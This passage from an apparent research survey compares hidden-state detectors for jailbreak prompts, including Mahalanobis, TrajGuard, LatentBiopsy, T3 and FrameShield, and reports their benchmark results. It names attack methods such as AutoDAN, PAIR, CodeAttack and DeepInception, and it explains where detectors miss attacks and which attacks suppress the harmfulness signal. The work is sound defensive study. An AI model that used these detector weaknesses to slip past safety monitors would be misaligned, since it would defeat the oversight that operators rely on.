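If the prompt at 3.5 were a new kind of jailbreak instead of a sonnet, its contrastive score would still be −8 because its position would be the same, and the detector would treat it as safer than the average harmless prompt. The one-class score would have flagged it first. When an attack is far from both groups, its contrastive score depends on the shapes of two groups it doesn't belong to.

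An attack can also lie close to harmless prompts and far from the attacks in the detector's reference set. Hua and colleagues tested their contrastive detectors on conversations that begin innocently and gradually become harmful. They report an accuracy of 11.2 per cent on these attacks when the reference set contained no such conversations. Adding five to ten examples improved accuracy dramatically, but someone has to notice a new kind of attack before examples of it can be collected.

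Li, Lu and colleagues found that detecting outliers in images also depends on the supplied examples. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outliers because they resemble cups, but it missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Anomaly detection in "quirky" models

A quirky model is a language model that researchers have trained to answer correctly in one context and by a faulty rule in another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built them with two names. If the prompt contains "Alice", the model answers correctly. If it contains "Bob", it makes a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if the first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to Alice's easy questions and used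 Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The AUROC was 0.95. (The detector's input was the output of linear probes at every layer.)

None of these questions is dangerous, so they provide only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. But the set-up does separate novelty from the property the detector is meant to find. Alice's hard questions, much like unusual harmless prompts, are new to the detector but have nothing wrong with them.

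One remaining flaw was that the name "Bob" was itself new to the detector. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose at EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, this made Mahalanobis detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. Part of the earlier success had probably come from recognising an unfamiliar name.

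The table gives AUROCs, averaged over layers, for two scores that use only trusted examples. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours.

| Task | Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis | Mistral 7B, local outlier factor | Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis | Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
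| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.848 | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 0.558 |

Both scores worked on arithmetic, where the AUROC often reached 1 with the best choice of layer and method, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Some of the failures can be explained without faulting the scores. Llama never learned to answer the sentence-implication questions differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. In the population task, Alice's correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones. This unintended shift could have confused any detector, though the scores still worked on Mistral. The failure on the sentiment task is harder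 to explain, because both scores did little better than chance on Llama even though the model's behaviour changed strongly.

The opposite error also occurred. Mistral did not learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet Mahalanobis distance separated the two sets of prompts with an AUROC of 0.875. The distance must have reflected some difference other than wrong answers.

Changing the distance formula helped little. The two scores' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The distance between the two groups of hidden states mattered more. No detector did well when the squared distance between the groups' centres was less than 1% of their total variance.

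Johnston and colleagues also tried a score that used the unlabelled test prompts. It gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary most compared with the trusted prompts. With all layers combined, its AUROC on the sentiment task was 0.975 on Mistral and 0.789 on Llama, while the better of the two scores in the table reached 0.658 and 0.541. The hidden states therefore contained a usable signal, at least on Mistral, but a detector fitted only to trusted examples could not identify the relevant direction. Li, Lu and colleagues measured a similar effect in image models. Keeping only the directions most useful for a given set of outliers raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but using directions chosen for one set made detection of other sets worse.

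### When novelty and harm coincide

Supporters of one-class detection reply that harmful prompts are themselves unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have to depart from ordinary language to work. Their detector, T3, is also trained only on harmless prompts, but it replaces distance with four statistics about how a prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the harmless examples. One version had an AUROC of 0.968 on AdvBench, compared with 0.274 for the mixture of Gaussians. The same version had an AUROC of only 0.679 on XSTest, which contains prompts that are easy to confuse with harmless ones.

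Two of T3's four statistics depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so attacks can stand out because they cluster tightly. Without those two statistics, the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection rose from about 1–2 per cent to 20–35 per cent in tests mostly on toxic text. They may help less in a live service, where attacks are rare and do not arrive together.

The reply is more plausible for the hidden states of a chat model than for sentence embeddings. A model trained to refuse has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it answers, and that distinction may account for much of the difference between their hidden states. Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts, for example, form a tight cluster that is well separated in angle from the harmless ones. If this holds generally, prompts far from the harmless examples will often be far away because they are harmful.

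For this to work, harmfulness must vary a lot between the two groups but little among harmless prompts, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the harmless spread. If the harmful group lies 10 units away along the harmfulness direction and harmless prompts have a spread of 1 there, the distance is 10. If the operator adds many lookalikes to the reference set and the spread grows to 4, the distance falls to 2.5. The shift must also outweigh ordinary variation in all the other directions. In the example with 100 coordinates, the harmful centre would have to be 9.8 spreads away, instead of 1.2, for the average squared distances to be equal.

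For this approach to work, unfamiliar harmless prompts must also differ less from familiar ones than harmful prompts do. JailDAM, a one-class detector for models that read images, lost much of its precision when Hua and colleagues added harmless prompts from unfamiliar sources. Many tests cannot reveal this problem because all their harmful prompts also come from a new source. T3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on harmful requests about code, but the harmless prompts in that test were general instructions, so a detector that flagged all code might have done nearly as well. Ganguly and colleagues, who developed T3, say the approach needs harmful and harmless content to be separable. When their harmless examples already contained profanity, no method did significantly better than chance.

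Finally, the jailbreak must leave the harmfulness signal in place while the model reads the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR and CodeAttack suppress it. A one-class detector might still catch a CodeAttack prompt because of its odd form, but it would then probably also flag harmless prompts of the same form.

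## Which layers and tokens carry the signal

A 32-layer model that reads a 100-token prompt computes 3,200 hidden states, and most distance detectors use only a few of them. Harmful and harmless prompts may lie far apart in some of these states and overlap in others. Several studies have measured where the two groups separate, and their results differ on the best layer.

### Choosing a layer with near-identical prompts

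Hua and colleagues use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of prompts, to choose the layer for their detectors. The prompts in each pair have almost the same wording, but only one is harmful. The researchers' example combines a question about how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site with one about how to snipe a person there. Because topic and style hardly differ within a pair, a gap between the hidden states of the harmful and harmless prompts is more likely to reflect harm.

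They compute three measures from the last-token states at each layer:

- Margin: the width of the gap that a flat boundary can leave between the two groups.
- Silhouette: (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all prompts, where a is a prompt's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. A value near 1 means two compact, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.
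- Distance ratio: the distance between the two group means, divided by the typical distance between prompts of the same group.

A layer's final score is the average of its rescaled margin, silhouette and ratio. If every vector at a layer were twice as long, the margin would roughly double, but the silhouette and ratio would stay the same. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so the margin is biased towards later layers unless the researchers first scale all vectors to the same length.

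Layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32 scored highest, and the procedure picked layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL's 28. Hua and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in the middle layers, although the layers chosen for Qwen are about three-quarters of the way through. Across all layers of both models, the score correlated with the detectors' actual performance at above 0.8. The score takes less than five minutes to compute, so it is a useful shortcut for choosing layers.

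The exact choice of layer depends on the prompts used to make it. When the researchers replaced the pairs with 100 general instructions and 100 unrelated AdvBench requests, the top layers on LLaVA were 20, 17 and 19. Small shifts may not matter much, since the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.974 at layer 14 and 0.986 at layer 16. The nearest-neighbour detector's false-alarm rate changed more, from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent, but it also varied a lot between training runs. Hua and colleagues did not use their test prompts to choose the layer, so the choice did not inflate these results.

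### Signals at other depths

Kadali and Papalexakis examined every layer of eight models. Three were base models without safety training, one was a Llama model with its safety training removed, and one was Mamba, which does not use attention. At each layer, they compressed the hidden states of all tokens into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a small classifier on them. They measured success by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was high in all eight models, and detection was already reliable in early layers.

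These jailbreaks were mostly role-play prompts and instructions to ignore the rules, with no optimised suffixes. Such prompts have a recognisable form, which early layers could detect without representing harm. The success on base models supports this explanation, because those models never learned to refuse.

The researchers also tested whether the informative layers affect behaviour. In the Llama model without safety training, they skipped every layer at which the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. But they counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the answer was garbled, and they did not compare the result with skipping the same number of other layers.

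*What Intermediate Layers Know* examines uncertainty instead of distance. At eight layers, the researchers converted each token's hidden state directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They computed the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many next tokens seem plausible, and measured whether it rose or fell across the prompt. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

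The trend in entropy across token positions was most informative at roughly 50 to 85 per cent of the model's depth. On Gemma-7b, one measure of this trend, the rank correlation between entropy and token position, had an average AUROC of 0.796 at about 69 per cent depth and 0.458 at the final layer. The drop was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.798 to 0.718, and negligible on Qwen3-8B, from 0.752 to 0.743. The average level of entropy, by contrast, was most informative at the final layer, so the best depth also depends on what the detector measures.

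The researchers report the layer at 69 per cent because it did best on average in the same tests, which biases the result upwards. Suppose eight layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement had an independent random error of typically 0.03. The best of the eight would then measure about 0.84 on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers make similar errors and the researchers averaged over several datasets and models.

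A bigger problem is that the researchers conclude the trend reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Another version of the trend, the share of steps at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama, but this fell to 0.348 against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, found the largest differences in much earlier layers, 3 and 4. They compared the hidden states of harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks at each layer, using a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They built their detector, ALERT, on layer 4. They cite HiddenDetect, the detector by Jiang and colleagues, as consistent with their finding, but Hua and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on LLaVA with layers 16 to 29.

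A large divergence does not guarantee good detection. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on harmless and plain harmful prompts, then tested them on jailbreaks made from AdvBench requests. About half the test prompts were attacks. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack optimise the prompt, while CodeChameleon hides the request in code. The table gives the accuracy on Llama-3-8B as Lin and colleagues added each part of their method.

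| Features | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three parts | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| Layer 4 | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
| Layer 4, with feed-forward features | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| The same, with weighted tokens | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Choosing layer 4 added 18 percentage points on CodeChameleon but almost nothing on AutoDAN, even though Lin and colleagues chose the layer using AutoDAN prompts. The large gain on AutoDAN came from replacing the hidden states with two vectors inside the feed-forward network. The network multiplies these vectors entry by entry, so a large entry in one is lost when the matching entry in the other is near zero. ALERT uses both vectors before they are multiplied. ALERT's success is therefore weak evidence that ordinary hidden states at layer 4 are enough.

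Over three benchmarks and the same three attacks, the full detector had an average accuracy of 96.3 per cent on Llama 3, 90.0 on Vicuna and 94.4 on Mistral. The best competitor on each model reached 75.8, 79.5 and 55.6 per cent respectively. Lin and colleagues call this "zero-shot" detection because the training data contain no jailbreaks, but the label is too generous for AutoDAN, since that attack influenced the choice of layer. One competitor, Gradient Cuff, had an accuracy of only 6.35 per cent in two of the tests on Mistral. Reversing its answers would have given almost 94 per cent, which suggests a problem with its set-up.

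### Why no layer number works everywhere

| Study | What it compared | Most informative layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, LLaVA | Paired prompts, last token | 14–16 of 32 |
| Hua and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | Paired prompts, last token | 20–22 of 28 |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Role-play jailbreaks, all tokens | From early layers onwards |
| *What Intermediate Layers Know* | Entropy trend over the prompt | About 50–85% of depth |
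| Lin and colleagues | Divergence, with AutoDAN jailbreaks | 3–4 |

These results are evidence against any fixed rule such as "use layer 16". Hua and colleagues' procedure selects different depths on two models, even with the same prompts and measures. The ALERT experiment shows that a layer can help with one attack but not another. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures themselves. Divergence responds to any difference between two groups, including length and style, whereas Hua and colleagues' pairs remove much of that difference.

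Within one model, the exact choice of layer may matter less, because neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. A developer can repeat the selection for every new model, or combine layers, as MTK does with its sequence of neighbour ranks. Combining layers protects against choosing one bad layer, but it also brings in layers that contribute mostly noise.

### The last token and averages over the prompt

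The last token can summarise a prompt because attention chooses what to copy from earlier tokens. Each attention unit gives every token i a relevance score s(i) and turns the scores into weights:

w(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

An attention head adds up information from all tokens up to the last one, in proportion to their weights, and the result becomes part of the last token's new state. A plain average over the prompt gives every token the same weight, including early tokens whose states the model computed before it reached the harmful part.

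Suppose 5 tokens in a 500-token prompt contain the harmful request, and their relevance scores are 3 points higher than those of the other 495. Each then gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, and together they get 17 per cent of the attention, compared with 1 per cent in a plain average. If the prompt grew to 5,000 tokens, their share would fall to 2 per cent. Attention therefore reduces dilution but does not prevent it, unless the model gives the harmful tokens higher scores or gathers their information over several layers.

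Hua and colleagues compared the last-token state with two averages on LLaVA. The table shows their results at layer 16.

| Hidden state | Nearest-neighbour, accuracy | Nearest-neighbour, AUROC | Mahalanobis, accuracy | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 92.0% | 0.977 | 91.0% | 0.986 |
| Average of last five tokens | 85.5% | 0.908 | 81.0% | 0.925 |
| Average of all tokens | 68.6% | 0.727 | 68.5% | 0.738 |

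The comparison somewhat favours the last token, because the researchers had selected the layers using last-token states. Averages might do better at other layers. Many prompts also contain pictures, which the model turns into tokens that dilute the average further. But the gap between the last token and the full average is large, at about 25 points, and it is similar at layers 14 and 15.

Averaging over all tokens can work with other features, as it did for ALERT's feed-forward features, which gave the accuracies of 93.8 to 98.6 per cent in the table above. Lin and colleagues improved on this plain average by giving less weight to unusual tokens. They computed the average token vector for harmless prompts and for harmful prompts, and made a token's weight fall exponentially with its distance from these two averages. A token 5 units farther from both gets 1/148 of the weight. This suppresses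 the strange text in many jailbreak templates and leaves more weight on the request. It should help less when the template consists of ordinary sentences, or when the request is in code or cipher.

### Hidden states during the answer

A detector can also check hidden states while the model is answering. *TrajGuard* found that, at the end of the prompt, the hidden states of many jailbreaks overlap with those of harmless prompts, then drift towards the harmful group as the model writes. The drift began almost at once on Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

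Their reference set consists of 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. The detector monitors eight layers and reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers. After every new token, it takes these steps:

1. At each layer, it averages the states of the last three tokens. It then subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the harmful group from the distance to the harmless group.
2. It smooths these differences over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages the eight layers. The result is r(t).
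3. It updates a running score, p(t) = 0.2 r(t) + 0.8 p(t−1), which starts at zero.
4. If the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer.
5. A language model then reads the prompt and the partial answer and judges whether the answer is safe. If it is unsafe, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the score returns to zero and the answer continues.

If r(t) jumped from 0 to 10 and stayed there, the running score would be 2.0, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7 over the first five tokens. With a threshold of 6, the score would first exceed the threshold at the fifth token, and the alarm would come at the seventh. If r(t) fell back to 0 after one token, the score would never rise above 2.

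The researchers chose the eight layers using jailbreaks that shared no prompts or templates with the test set, which avoids the bias described above. However, their selection rule could pick layers where jailbreaks do not look harmful at all. The rule measures how far a jailbreak's hidden state must move in a random direction to leave the harmful region, and selects layers where this distance is small. By the published formula, a state already outside the region has a distance of zero.

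The researchers tested the system with 12 attacks on four models. On average, the attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time without a defence and about 5 per cent with the full system. The paper describes this as a 95 per cent defence rate, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The system stopped about 92 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It did less well on requests in cipher, where the attacks' average success rate fell from 29 to 14 per cent. The results only partly support the researchers' argument that the model must decode such a request to answer it, and that its hidden states should therefore reveal the request's meaning.

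The low false-alarm rate depends heavily on the language model that acts as judge. On Vicuna, the full system raised the rate by 1.0 percentage point over the undefended model, which already refused some harmless prompts. Without the judge, the increase was 18.4 points. The distance score triggered an average of 0.06 judge calls per ordinary instruction and 0.47 per prompt from XSTest, which contains many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

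The distance score saves time, adding 190 milliseconds per answer compared with 750 for a version that called the judge every 40 tokens without distances. Both had the same false-alarm rate. The researchers did not report how many attacks the version without distances stopped, so it is unclear how much the distances add to detection.

Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, studied the first eight tokens of the answer in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Xu added an optimised suffix to each of 800 harmful requests, but the model complied with only 47 of them. Xu's detector averages the eight tokens' hidden states at layer 9, which Xu selected using only the training data. It then finds the five nearest stored refusals and the five nearest stored harmful answers. Its score is the distance to the refusals minus the distance to the harmful answers.

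The test compared 14 harmful answers with 226 refusals. The AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.587. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and AUPRC averages it over the possible detection rates. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.06, because 14 of the 240 answers were harmful. The reported accuracy of 88.3 per cent and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers but also flagged 27 refusals, so only about a third of its alarms were correct. A rule that never raised an alarm would have had a higher accuracy of 94.2 per cent.

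This test is also easier than a deployed detector's task. Refusals and compliant answers usually begin with different words, and Xu optimised the suffixes to make the model begin with a word such as "Sure". The first eight hidden states may largely reflect those words, which a simple text filter could also detect. A deployed detector would have to tell harmful compliance from ordinary helpful answers, and Xu found these two groups slightly less well separated than harmful answers and refusals.

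Waiting helps mainly because the answer can reveal what the prompt concealed, as with the PAIR attacks that Chua and colleagues measured. But detection can also work at the end of the prompt. Hua and colleagues separated many jailbreaks from harmless prompts at the last token, using a learned projection and a reference set that included some jailbreaks. *TrajGuard* found overlap at that point, but it reduced the states with PCA, which can discard a useful direction, and its harmful references were plain instructions.

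Waiting also has drawbacks. The *TrajGuard* system typically stopped attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. An operator must either show the user the text generated before the stop or hold back the start of every answer. With a threshold set for single tokens, a 128-token answer also has 128 chances to cross it by accident, though smoothing and the three-token rule reduce the risk. The operator should therefore calibrate the threshold on complete harmless answers.

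## Benchmark tests of Gaussian and subspace detectors on text

### One angle from 200 harmless prompts

LatentBiopsy is one of the simplest detectors in this family because it reduces each prompt to a single angle before the model starts to answer. Llorente-Saguer tested it on three versions each of two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The base version had no safety training, and the chat version did. The third was an "abliterated" chat model, which could no longer refuse because the direction in the hidden states that drives refusals had been found and removed from its weights.

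Each test compared AdvBench's 520 harmful requests with 520 ordinary instructions from outside the reference set. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the precision Llorente-Saguer reports at a 90 per cent detection rate.

| Model | Version | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Base | 0.964 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Chat | 0.950 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Abliterated | 0.952 | 10% |
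| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Base | 0.959 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Chat | 0.942 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Abliterated | 0.937 | 12% |

Removing the ability to refuse barely changed the AUROC, which was slightly higher for base models than for chat models. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a model represents harmful intent separately from the mechanism that produces refusals, and that this representation probably forms before safety training. If so, removing an open model's ability to refuse would not disable a detector that reads its hidden states.

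The angles varied much less among harmful prompts than among harmless ones, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 degrees and 10 to 16 degrees respectively. The harmful prompts' angles were above the harmless average in all three versions of Qwen3.5 and below it in all three versions of Qwen2.5, but this difference may only reflect the arbitrary sign of a principal component.

Hidden states can make similar angles with a given direction and still differ from each other, just as the ribs of an open umbrella all make the same angle with the handle but point in different directions. When Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector to harmful prompts instead, new harmful prompts received higher anomaly scores than harmless ones, so the score worked only when reversed. The harmful prompts therefore probably have similar angles but don't form a compact group in the full space.

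According to Llorente-Saguer, the angles are most likely similar because AdvBench's requests share a narrow sentence pattern. This could also explain the other findings, since a model doesn't need safety training to represent a sentence pattern. The comparison with 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest fits this explanation too. In all six models, every harmful request scored higher than every lookalike (an AUROC of 1). In the Qwen3.5 models, this was true at every layer, including the earliest, which mostly capture local patterns. Because the detector uses only the last token, even a difference in closing punctuation could separate two collections.

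Llorente-Saguer chose each model's layer by its AUROC on the test prompts. The resulting bias is limited, because the best and worst layers differed by less than 0.08 in AUROC. A more serious problem is that both models have fewer than a billion parameters and come from the same developer.

The choice of reference direction may not matter much either. On the chat version of Qwen2.5, the angle to the average harmless vector worked slightly better than the angle to the first component. Using up to three more components lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 across the six models.

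### Sparse features and larger models

One-class detection looks weaker on larger models and more varied data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. These detectors use the guarded model's hidden states at the last token of its finished answer, so they have more information than LatentBiopsy but can only withhold an answer the model has already written. They may also partly detect refusals, which harmless prompts rarely provoke.

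The method passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers called features. Some of these autoencoders have 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active for a given text. Similar texts tend to share active features, so the researchers expected harmless texts within one cluster to vary in only a few ways. In Llama 3, about 22 principal components captured 90 per cent of the variance in a typical cluster's most common features, compared with 72 for all features and all harmless data.

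FreqMask-KM, the simpler of their two detectors, works in three steps:

1. It groups the feature lists of harmless texts into clusters.
2. It keeps only the features that are active most often across all the harmless texts.
3. It finds the cluster centre nearest to a new text and adds up the absolute differences between the two over the features it kept.

The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster and measures how badly it rebuilds the hidden state. This error is a learned counterpart to the subspace residual.

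For each model, the researchers collected about 206,000 harmless texts, including the harmless parts of the test collections. The harmful texts were dangerous requests, hateful language and HarmBench attacks made with eight methods. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The linear probe is included for comparison and, unlike the other detectors, was trained on harmful examples.

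| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756, 26% | 0.780, 34% | 0.762, 29% | 0.794, 36% | 0.982, 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892, 46% | 0.881, 66% | 0.914, 68% | 0.896, 69% | 0.993, 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913, 41% | 0.906, 38% | 0.937, 46% | 0.912, 45% | 0.972, 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914, 46% | 0.942, 64% | 0.915, 43% | 0.917, 58% | 0.993, 96% |
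| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843, 42% | 0.925, 73% | 0.900, 54% | 0.919, 72% | 0.990, 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901, 64% | 0.861, 62% | 0.856, 26% | 0.904, 64% | 0.983, 94% |

On Llama 3, the best one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.937. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, however, it caught only 46 per cent of the harmful texts, while the probe caught about twice as many. The probe's advantage might shrink on kinds of harm missing from its training data, which one-class detectors are meant to handle.

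The sparse features added little on average. Over the five larger models, plain Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. The large reference set probably helped the Mahalanobis score. Its 206,000 texts provide about 50 per coordinate for a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so the covariance matrix is much easier to estimate than with a few hundred prompts.

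Evidence is mixed on whether the relevant features differ between neighbourhoods. When Chen and colleagues chose the most common features separately for each cluster instead of once for all the data, the mean AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Discarding the rarer features helped considerably on GPT-oss and Gemma but made almost no difference on Llama 3 and Qwen3.

The researchers also prove that FreqMask-KM can learn the shape of the harmless data from a limited sample if harmless texts vary in only a few features within each cluster. They note that this does not guarantee that harmful texts lie outside that shape.

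Harmless texts can lie outside the range covered by the reference set. When the researchers tested FreqMask-KM on two more harmless collections that were missing from the reference set, its AUROC dropped to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. They then rescaled the scores in each cluster using 1 per cent of the harmful texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. This is a large gain from a few labelled examples, but the detector is no longer one-class because it now uses harmful texts as well as harmless ones.

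### Typical prompts in a separate encoder

T3, the detector by Ganguly and colleagues, turns each prompt into vectors with three separate sentence encoders and doesn't use the guarded model. An operator can therefore install T3 in front of a model whose hidden states they can't access, but T3 can't use anything the guarded model has learned about harm.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every harmless reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest harmless neighbour. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, and records whether this ball contains any reference prompts and what share of them. With three encoders, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 turns these numbers into a score using either a mixture of Gaussians or a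 one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the harmless data.

The "FPR@95" values that Ganguly and colleagues report fit the share of attacks that T3 misses at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, although they describe the measure as the false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95 per cent. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, the reported rate is 4.35 per cent, which equals 2 out of 46 but matches no whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, the rate of 22.17 per cent equals 133 out of 600 but matches no whole number out of 1,500. The error rates given earlier for T3 with and without its batch statistics are probably missed attacks too.

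On this reading, the detection rates at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate are as follows. The Mahalanobis column shows the AUROC of a plain one-class score on sentence embeddings.

| Harmful prompts | Mahalanobis, AUROC | T3 with mixture, AUROC | T3 with mixture, detection | T3 with SVM, AUROC | T3 with SVM, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.968 | 84% | 0.958 | 83% |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.758 | 33% | 0.810 | 42% |
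| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.759 | 46% | 0.862 | 55% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.828 | 41% | 0.759 | 32% |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.728 | 22% | 0.608 | 12% |

T3 improves greatly on Mahalanobis distance, but it catches more than about half of the harmful prompts only on AdvBench. Testing on AdvBench alone would therefore greatly overstate its performance. Results were better on toxic and hateful text, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99.

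T3 caught 44 of the 46 attacks made with HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, even though such prompts should look typical. But the reference set contained only 1,250 general prompts from one collection, so T3 may have reacted to the style of the questions as much as to their purpose.

### Separating the goal from the framing

Another approach removes irrelevant variation before measuring how unusual a prompt is. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's goal, which is what the user wants, from its framing, which is how the prompt presents the request. For example, a user whose goal is to cheat in an online exam might frame the request as a scene in a film script. Their detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framings.

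To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to combine goals with different framings, producing 6,269 prompts including the originals. They then trained a small network to turn the guarded model's hidden states into a goal vector and a framing vector. The training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and does the same for framing. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires them to preserve enough information to rebuild the hidden state.

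FrameShield takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts as its reference set and finds their principal components. It sets aside the main components, which together hold 80 per cent of the variance, and computes

s = Σ (deviation along component j)² / (variance along component j)

over the remaining ones. This is the part of the squared Mahalanobis distance that comes from directions in which harmless framings vary little. The threshold is the 95th percentile, so about 5 per cent of harmless prompts should raise an alarm.

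At the model's final layer, accuracy ranged from 58 per cent on Llama-2-7B to 82 per cent on Llama-3-8B. Farzam and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, but together these imply the error rates if every model faced the same test prompts. The Llama-2 results require about half the prompts to be harmful, and the Llama-3 results require about half to be harmless. With equal groups, the approximate rates are:

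| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Implied detection rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 0.79 | 68% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 0.74 | 60% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 0.75 | 72% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 0.75 | 99% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 0.70 | 98% | 82% |

On several models, the threshold did not keep the false alarm rate near 5 per cent. This may be because the formula used to justify it assumes Gaussian data, and the framing vectors may not be Gaussian. Calibrating the threshold on a separate sample of harmless prompts would have exposed the problem.

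A second version of FrameShield uses the layer that best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. Its accuracy was between 74 and 94 per cent, and on all eight models it beat JBShield, an earlier method that detects toxic and jailbreak concepts in hidden states. This version is not strictly one-class, because it uses harmful prompts to choose the layer. The final-layer version also needs harmful prompts, to train the network that separates goals from framings.

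It is also unclear how much of FrameShield's success comes from framing. In one of the researchers' examples, a film consultant explains how a character cheats in exams, and in another, how a character protects creative work from piracy. A detector that used only the framing could not tell these prompts apart, but the framing vector also contains information about the goal. On Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22 per cent of the vector's variance and the goal explained 18 per cent. Farzam and colleagues deliberately leave some overlap between framing and goal, partly because removing all of it could discard information that the detector needs.

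FrameShield would work equally well on new kinds of goal if framing were enough. The researchers tested this by leaving some goal categories out of the harmless reference set. With the selected layer, accuracy on the new categories fell from 94 to 65 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81 to 59 per cent on Vicuna-13B, but rose from 76 to 83 per cent on both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Harmful examples at every layer

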